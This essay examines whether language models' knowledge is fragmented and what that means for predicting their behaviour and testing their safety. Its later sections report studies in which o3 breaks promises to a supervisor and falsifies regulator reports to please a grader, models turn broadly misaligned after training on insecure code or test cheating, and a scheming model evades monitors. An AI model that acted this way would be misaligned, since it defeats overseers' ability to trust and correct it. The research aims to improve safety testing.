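The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2008 that such a division can be useful even to a mind without limits on memory or processing power, depending on how that mind forms beliefs. Perception, for example, may produce some beliefs automatically, before we can check them. In a fully unified mind, a false belief of this kind would immediately affect everything and might displace the beliefs that could have exposed it. In a divided mind, it at first affects only one part, so beliefs in other parts survive to correct it. Suppose a woman steps onto a glass floor high above a street and instantly believes she is about to fall. She can calm herself only because she still knows the floor is safe.

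Training may affect language models in a similarly automatic way, since Slocum's documents implanted plausible claims despite warnings. The model that used the false law of gravity could still recognise the law as false when asked to criticise it. If the false law had replaced the true one everywhere in the model, the model would have had nothing to check it against. But keeping the two laws separate also let the model go on using the false one in its calculations. Egan's argument therefore works best for a mind that eventually compares its parts.

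*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of Richens's theorem in which an agent that plans well with a certain set of actions must have an accurate model of those actions, but not necessarily of any others. The paper also shows that a partial model can save work, because the agent considers fewer actions. If a task takes five steps and there are 20 possible actions at each step, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences to search. If only four actions are worth considering, there are 4⁵ = 1,024.

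Khetarpal and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to move three blocks close together, using a language model to predict the result of each action. A search through all the actions did not find a solution within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first selected the actions that seemed possible, the search needed an average of 2.75 simulations. These are averages over only four runs. With a partial model, however, the search can never succeed if the selection leaves out a necessary action. They therefore propose giving unselected actions a small probability.

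### Information that is available for some tasks

Someone who has known the word "dreamt" since childhood may still be unable to name an English word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain someone's behaviour, we must specify both what she knows and when that information is available to her. They propose an "access table", which lists the information available for each purpose. Here is part of such a table for GPT-4, based on the reversal curse experiments.

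| Task | Is the link between Tom Cruise and his mother available? |
|---|---|
| Name Tom Cruise's mother | Yes |
| Name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son | No |
| Name her son when the prompt states the fact | Yes |

With this table, we no longer have to decide whether GPT-4 "really" knows who Tom Cruise's mother is. Elga and Rayo think access tables also help explain the difference between knowing a fact and knowing how to do something. For instance, a bank manager might be able to open a safe when her hand is on the dial but not recite the combination over the phone.

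*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) turns this idea into a theory of decisions. An agent has a separate set of probabilities for each condition in which it might make a choice, and chooses the action with the highest expected value under the set for its current condition. Suppose that while walking along Nassau Street, Lewis was 90% sure it ran east–west, but on the train he was only 10% sure. Someone offers him a bet that costs $5 and pays $10 if the street runs east–west. On the street, the bet's expected value to him is 0.9 × $10 − $5 = $4, so he accepts it. On the train, it is 0.1 × $10 − $5 = −$4, so he refuses.

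Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue in *The Fragmentation of Belief* that people store beliefs in separate data structures and usually update one structure at a time. They think each structure stays consistent, but two of them can contradict each other or contain copies of the same belief. They contrast this with the view that all our beliefs form a single web.

| Question | Single web | Separate stores |
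|---|---|---|
| What happens to old beliefs that contradict a new one? | The mind removes them | They can survive in other stores |
| Does an irrelevant change of setting affect what people recall? | Not usually | Often |
| Which beliefs are hardest to change? | Logic and mathematics, because so much depends on them | Beliefs with the most copies, such as "I am a good person" |

Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw some of their evidence from experiments on conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, researchers repeatedly ring the bell without providing food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. The same effect occurs in people, and it can survive as many as 160 trials of ringing the bell without food. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the training in the second room changed only one copy of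 the association and that returning to the first room brings back another.

But the dog might have a single, consistent belief that the bell means food in the first room and not in the second, which would be a sensible conclusion from its experience. Contradictions like Lewis's are better evidence of separate stores, because no difference between the street and the train could make all three of his beliefs true.

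The last row of the table matches the two possible reasons why Slocum's model resisted the false law of gravity. The model would have resisted because so much else depends on the real law if its knowledge forms a single web, or because it had read the real law so often if its knowledge is held in separate stores.

### Does fragmentation explain behaviour or only describe it?

Saying that Lewis missed the contradiction because his beliefs were in different fragments explains nothing if our only evidence for the fragments is that he missed it. An access table has the same weakness, because we can add a row whenever an agent does something unexpected. A table with one row for every past observation will fit them all without predicting the next one.

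Calling a mind fragmented may do little to explain why a chess player overlooks a move. The player knows the rules and can see every piece, but doesn't realise that his move allows an easy checkmate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes his own mistake of this kind as a problem "of access, not ignorance". He finds fragmentation more promising than a rival theory in which the player gives some probability to an impossible situation, but still calls fragmentation "a crude simplification". It's hard to say which two separate stores would have held the relevant facts. The player may just not have calculated far enough. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from accounts that attribute such failures to how a mind processes its representations.

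Bendaña and Mandelbaum define stores partly by what a mind can access at the same time. By this definition, two stores that a mind can access only one at a time hardly differ from one store with a poor search procedure. Bendaña and Mandelbaum ask what evidence could distinguish poor organisation from poor search, and admit they have "absolutely no idea" how to answer.

Researchers can make more progress with artificial networks because they can look inside them. Coda-Forno's team found signs that models trained to answer in both directions store one fact as two separate entries, which is a problem of how knowledge is organised. Biran's team corrected some failures on two-step questions by passing activity through the early layers again. Those were failures of search, because the model already had both facts.

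Such findings can make an access table predictive. Zhang's team found that an ordinary network can use a fact as the second step of an inference only if the fact appeared in that role during training. Anyone who knows this rule and the training data can fill in the table for new two-step questions before testing the network, and a wrong entry would count against the rule. We must also define the tasks in advance, without reference to whether the agent succeeds, because if we call a task "easy to access" only after seeing a correct answer, no result could prove us wrong. In Lewis's case, we would need a way to tell which set of probabilities he was using before he responded to the bet.

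*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes five scores for agents that carry out long tasks, covering abilities such as keeping track of information over time and changing plans after a failure. Researchers would measure these scores by altering the agent's task, for example by inserting a fact that contradicts later information or by returning different kinds of error from a tool. Upreti and colleagues predict that two agents with the same overall success rate but different scores will fail in different ways once people use them. They leave testing this prediction to future work.

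### Competent in each domain, but not across them

The theorem does limit how far a competent agent's fragments can contradict each other. Suppose we test the robot with δ = 0.5 on the door twice, giving it instructions first in English and then in French. If it is competent in both languages, each estimate must be within about 0.2 of the true value of 0.7. Its choices in one language can't imply that the door opens 90% of the time while its choices in the other imply 20%. Lewis could keep his contradictory beliefs because, presumably, none of his journeys depended on the exact direction of the street or the railway.

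Even so, two fragments can agree without being connected. The robot might have learned about the door twice, once in each language. If someone then repaired the door and told the robot only in English, unconnected fragments would disagree. The theorem can't reveal such a division because it assumes that the probabilities never change, yet revising a fact is one of the best tests of whether a system has joined its knowledge together.

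How much an agent must combine its knowledge depends on its goals. A robot that works in a kitchen on some days and in a garage on others could use two unrelated models. If it also has to fetch a drill from the garage to fix a kitchen shelf, it must combine what it knows about both places. It still doesn't need to store everything in one structure, since an agent that writes out its steps can bring the facts together when it needs them. But if developers test an agent in 100 domains one at a time, they don't test whether it can combine knowledge from any of the 4,950 possible pairs. Good results in every domain are evidence that the agent has usable information about each, but they are a poor guide to how it will pursue a goal that depends on two of them.

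## How well does what a model knows predict what it will do?

To predict what someone will do, we usually work out what she believes and what she wants. If a woman wants to catch a noon flight and believes the metro is closed, she will probably take a taxi. Decision theorists make this method exact. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person wants it, and expect her to choose the action a with the highest

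expected utility(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

Her beliefs supply the probabilities P and her desires supply the utilities U.

The formula assumes that she can use everything she knows when she acts. If her knowledge is fragmented, we also need to know which parts she will have in mind at that moment. Her beliefs and desires are also hard to separate. She might take a taxi because she thinks the metro is closed or because she dislikes crowds, and we can't rule out one explanation without assuming something about the other. We could ask her, but a speaker in Jessica's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* points out that people's reported beliefs don't necessarily explain their decisions.

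### People who know better than they act

A patient called E.V.R. was a successful professional before he developed a tumour at the base of his frontal lobes. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes his as probably the best-documented case of emotional and behavioural change after damage to this region. When Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio gave him descriptions of social problems in 1991, he could suggest ways to handle them and foresee the consequences as well as healthy people can. But his decisions in his own life repeatedly turned out badly, so his answers did not predict his behaviour.

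Damasio proposed that E.V.R. had the knowledge but lacked the feelings that normally steer people away from bad options. Some of the evidence comes from a card game in which certain packs pay large rewards but lose money overall. Healthy players learned to avoid these packs, and their skin response changed just before they took a card from one, as if in warning. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes kept choosing from the bad packs.

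Other researchers doubt that such patients' social knowledge is intact. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with damage in this area, nine with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people. Only the first group had trouble interpreting emotions that people expressed without words. Such a patient might give excellent answers about a quarrel a researcher describes, yet fail to notice that his own colleague is angry. He would then be missing information that the researcher's description would have given him.

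People sometimes disregard a requirement of a task even though they have understood it. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) call this goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*. For example, a person might correctly repeat the instruction to switch columns at a plus sign, then see the plus sign and carry on down the same column. Duncan (1995), in *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes*, says this neglect is characteristic of patients with frontal lobe damage. He connects it with how people select goals when a situation is new or gives them only weak prompts. In his view, the same process helps to explain differences in general intelligence and the trouble healthy people have doing two things at once.

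Interviews may also be misleading partly because ordinary life provides weaker prompts than an interviewer does. An interviewer picks out the problem, describes it and asks for a solution. In ordinary life, people have to notice for themselves that they have a problem and that something they know is relevant to it.

### Recalling five facts without being asked

Suppose an AI agent has to book a team dinner, and five facts matter. One guest is vegetarian, another uses a wheelchair, the usual restaurant closes on Mondays, the company doesn't pay for alcohol, and the director hates loud music. When someone asks the agent about any of these facts, it answers correctly 90% of the time. If it recalls each fact just as reliably when nobody asks, and the failures are independent, it will recall all five

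0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

of the time. An agent that scores 90% on a quiz would therefore miss something at about two dinners in five.

The failures may not be independent. If the agent forgets all five facts on the same occasions, perhaps whenever a request arrives in an unfamiliar format, it will succeed 90% of the time. If it never forgets more than one fact at once, forgetting each fact ruins a different 10% of the dinners, and the agent succeeds only 50% of the time. The same quiz score is compatible with any success rate from 50% to 90%, and only a test of the whole task can show the actual rate.

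The agent may also recall facts more or less reliably in the task than in the quiz. A quiz question about a guest's diet is a stronger cue than a bare request to book a restaurant, but a booking form with a box for each requirement might be stronger still. The 60% and 99% in this table are invented to show how much cues could matter.

| Situation | Recall of each fact | Recall of all five, if independent |
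|---|---|---|
| A bare request | 60% | 8% |
| As good as the quiz | 90% | 59% |
| A form with a box for each fact | 99% | 95% |

Wrong answers don't set an upper limit on what a model can do, because it may recall a fact in one context but not in another. GPT-4 usually failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, Tom Cruise, but a task that mentioned him would have given it the cue it needed. A developer who concludes from a failed quiz that a model lacks a fact may be surprised when the model uses that fact after reading an ordinary document.

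A cue can affect whether a model considers a fact, even when the fact is in its context. In one experiment, Højmark and colleagues gave models a small programming task and a note saying which coding styles two parties preferred. The models often did the task without considering the note. When the researchers added an instruction to think explicitly about the preferences, the models discussed them in their written reasoning much more often.

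### Working out the best action and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether a model acts on a calculation it has just written down. The model has a set of coloured buttons, each with its own average reward, and tries to collect as much as it can in 50 presses. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard algorithm called UCB solves this by giving every button a score and pressing the one with the highest. In a common version, the score after t presses is

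average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is how often the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after 22 presses, one button has paid an average of 0.5 over 20 presses and another 0.3 over two. Their scores are about 1.06 and 2.06, so the algorithm chooses the second button, because the player knows so little about it. It always tries an untested button before returning to a familiar one.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. But even when they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases, it chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.)

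Neither missing knowledge nor failed retrieval can explain the choice, because the model had retrieved the principle and applied it correctly, and the result was in its context. Written reasoning often connects what a model knows with what it does, but here the model's choice did not follow from the result.

Gemma2 27B did almost as well as the algorithm when the researchers had it try every button at the start. Its main weakness was not exploring on its own, so a score from the original game would underestimate how well it can choose once it has the information. If the history given to a smaller version, with 2 billion weights, contained many presses of one button, the model chose that button again up to 96% of the time, even if the rewards were low.

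Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion-weight model and a 9-billion-weight one with reinforcement learning, which favoured the written reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. Both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The smaller model also tried more of the buttons, and a bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, the smaller model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss.

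Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. These results show that two small models acted better after training, which is less direct evidence about the gap than comparing the models' calculations with their choices. All the Gemma2 models are small and date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

### Are a model's preferences consistent?

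The usual method of prediction also requires an agent to have fairly stable desires. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have them by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

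One test of consistency is whether preferences are circular, as when someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of preference, two of which are circular. A model that chose at random would therefore have circular preferences 25% of the time. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

The researchers also tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and chose the values that best fitted

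P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has an average utility one point higher than y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This description fitted larger models better.

One result suggests that models combine their preferences with their knowledge. The researchers asked about uncertain outcomes, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, without stating the probabilities. In more capable models, the utility of that outcome was close to the average utility of the possible winners, weighted by how likely each was to win. This requires a model's preferences about candidates to be consistent with its expectations about the election.

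These preferences are less useful for predicting how a model answers open questions. When asked, for example, which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. That is much better than chance with many paintings to choose from, but the preferences still fail to predict many of the choices.

The method's limits may also make the preferences look more meaningful than they are. Models could not decline to choose or say that two outcomes were equally good. A model that always answered "A" would look indifferent once the researchers averaged the results from the two orders in which the options were presented. A model that only rated how pleasant each description sounds would also have no circular preferences, so their absence doesn't require a value system.

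Most importantly, the models only stated preferences, and nothing depended on their answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country's population if asked directly, and they regard the pattern of choices as its implicit values. But the choices and the denial are both answers to questions, so neither shows how GPT-4o would divide an aid budget between two countries.

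### Do failures point in one direction?

If a model pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should lead to similar results each time. If it is merely unreliable, they should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by running models on the same task at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a taxi should stop at kilometre 10. One driver always stops at 13, so her bias is 3, her variance is 0 and her mean squared error is 9. Another stops at 7 half the time and at 13 the other half. His average is right, so his bias is 0, but his variance is 9 and his error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first driver and 100% for the second.

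Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and AI safety questions. When models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially less consistent.

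As Qwen3 models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts. The researchers point out that an agent often can't do this in the real world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that when advanced AI fails on a complex task, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics on the forum LessWrong thought this went too far. RobertM's post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper blurs its technical definition of incoherence with the everyday meaning. The paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes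 more reliable. If bias² falls from 8 to 0.5 and variance from 2 to 1.5, total error falls from 10 to 2, but the share from variance rises from 20% to 75%.

In the discussion of that post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for safety. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the main finding. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no particular effort to change its make-up, so it is worth knowing what the remaining failures will look like.

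*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer attempts vary more than shorter ones. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can, so the extra variety would come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

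Error-incoherence doesn't measure fragmentation either. A model might give different answers because it recalls different facts on each attempt, but it might also be guessing. Fragmentation can also produce consistent errors. Berglund's models failed to reverse facts almost every time, and a model that always overlooks the same fact will always make the same mistake.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in a way that affected these tasks. They expect bias to dominate where training does reward the wrong thing. So we can learn little from their results about a model that has learned to please whoever scores its work.

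### Whom does the model serve?

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's output. A model that tries to do what people want and one that tries to score well with the grader behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what people want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set swaps what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

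Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a programming task. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
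|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The early and late versions differed in a similar way in a second task, where a model had to falsify reports to regulators to succeed. The researchers also taught models about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the later versions followed the grader's taste more than the earlier ones did. Their choices between the tastes of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

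The documents have to put two parties in conflict because models combine new beliefs with their existing goals. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European law prefers a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must want it to follow European law and adopted the style. From its behaviour alone, the researchers might have thought it was trying to please European regulators.

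The method works only if the model uses the taught facts when it acts. If a model can recite what the grader wants but doesn't think of it while programming, its two copies will behave alike, as they would if the model didn't care about the grader. This is a problem in practice. All versions of o3 could say what the grader preferred almost every time they were asked. But in ten of the sets of tasks, even the late version's longest reasoning mentioned any of the taught preferences only about 11% of the time. For the early version, the figure was about 1%.

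The late version might therefore side with the grader more often only because it recalls the grader's preferences more often. Højmark and colleagues checked this by keeping only the attempts in which the written reasoning correctly stated a preference. In those attempts, the late version still sided with the grader more often than the early one. Few attempts from the early version passed this filter, so the comparison is noisy, but better recall doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

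A wrong answer can also reflect a model's goals rather than what it knows. The researchers taught the model that pleases OpenAI's leadership about two rival coding styles, one preferred by European law and one by the leadership. When they asked which style European law prefers, it was right only 27% of the time. In a repeat of the test, 18% of its answers came after reasoning that recalled both preferences correctly, but it still gave the leadership's choice to please them. A copy that learned only the documents about European law answered correctly every time. The usual method of prediction treats answers as evidence of a model's beliefs, but these answers were partly evidence of its goal of pleasing the leadership.

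A model's goals may also influence which facts it recalls. When the versions of o3 mentioned a taught preference while programming, it was almost always the grader's, although they had learned just as much about the other party.

### A change that spreads everywhere

Some kinds of training change a model's behaviour far beyond the task it was trained on. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example arguing that AIs should rule over humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when users in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on security. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant writes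 it.

A disposition can affect all of a model's behaviour without connecting any of its facts, so the effect of a lesson about code on what the model said about politics doesn't necessarily mean that everything inside the model is connected. A bad mood can make someone short with his children and his colleagues without teaching him anything about how they are related. Similarly, training might shift a model's internal activity in roughly the same way whatever the question is. Its answers would become more hostile on every subject, but it would still be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

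Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow training. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on the test questions, which gives some support to the idea that narrow training shifts a general disposition. That disposition may still depend on the setting, because some questions brought out much worse answers than others. The researchers could partly predict which questions would do this from a model's activity before the narrow training.

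A model's dispositions can also differ from its beliefs. Jose and Stastny's model defended cheating on coding tests as acceptable, but learning to cheat still made it broadly misaligned.

Conversely, a model could have an excellent, well-connected picture of the world and pursue different goals depending on the prompt. Bad behavior in many settings is therefore weak evidence about how well a model has connected its knowledge, and well-connected knowledge is weak evidence that it has a stable goal.

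### Hidden goals and misleading tests

Patchy knowledge could make AI systems safer in one respect. A model that secretly pursues its own goal has to recall many facts unprompted, such as who is monitoring it, what it has already told them and what an honest model would do next. If it needs five such facts at each of 20 steps, and recalls each 90% of the time independently, the chance that all 100 recalls succeed is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Hägele's finding that errors become less consistent over long tasks also suggests this.

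This calculation is too reassuring, because it assumes that the model has to recall every fact afresh at each step and that a single lapse ruins the plan. A model could instead write the facts down once and keep them in its context, which would raise the chance to 59% if the notes were complete and it always acted on them. Human overseers could find these notes, but models don't always write down what influences them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Many lapses would also go unnoticed, and a plan that usually fails may still succeed once if thousands of copies of a model attempt it.

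Some harmful behaviour requires very little connected knowledge. To break its promise, the late version of o3 only had to act on one belief about the grader, not keep up a long deception, and programming tasks contain many reminders that someone will check the result. Patchy knowledge hinders elaborate plans more than it hinders bad habits or opportunism.

The same patchiness makes safety tests less informative. A model that explains in an interview why it should keep promises may still break one while fixing a program, much as E.V.R. gave good advice but managed his own life badly. A model that fails to answer a question about a dangerous technique may still use the technique when a file it is reading contains the missing cue. Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. Gemma2 27B, for example, played its game badly until the researchers had it try every button.

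Anyone who relies on a model's patchy knowledge for safety has to show that the model can't combine the relevant facts in the situations that matter. Tests in other situations can't show this, since a model with patchy knowledge may fail to combine facts in one situation and succeed in another. Patchy knowledge is also likely to offer less protection over time, because users want agents that remember what matters throughout long tasks without reminders, and developers train them to do so.

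Tests would be more informative if they resembled the conditions in which people will use the model and measured recall and action separately. To show that a model can't do something dangerous, testers should supply the cues and facts it might come across and see whether it still fails. To show that it behaves well, they should change its beliefs about who is watching and what those observers reward, and see whether its behaviour stays the same. If it does, they also have to check that the model had those beliefs in mind when it acted.
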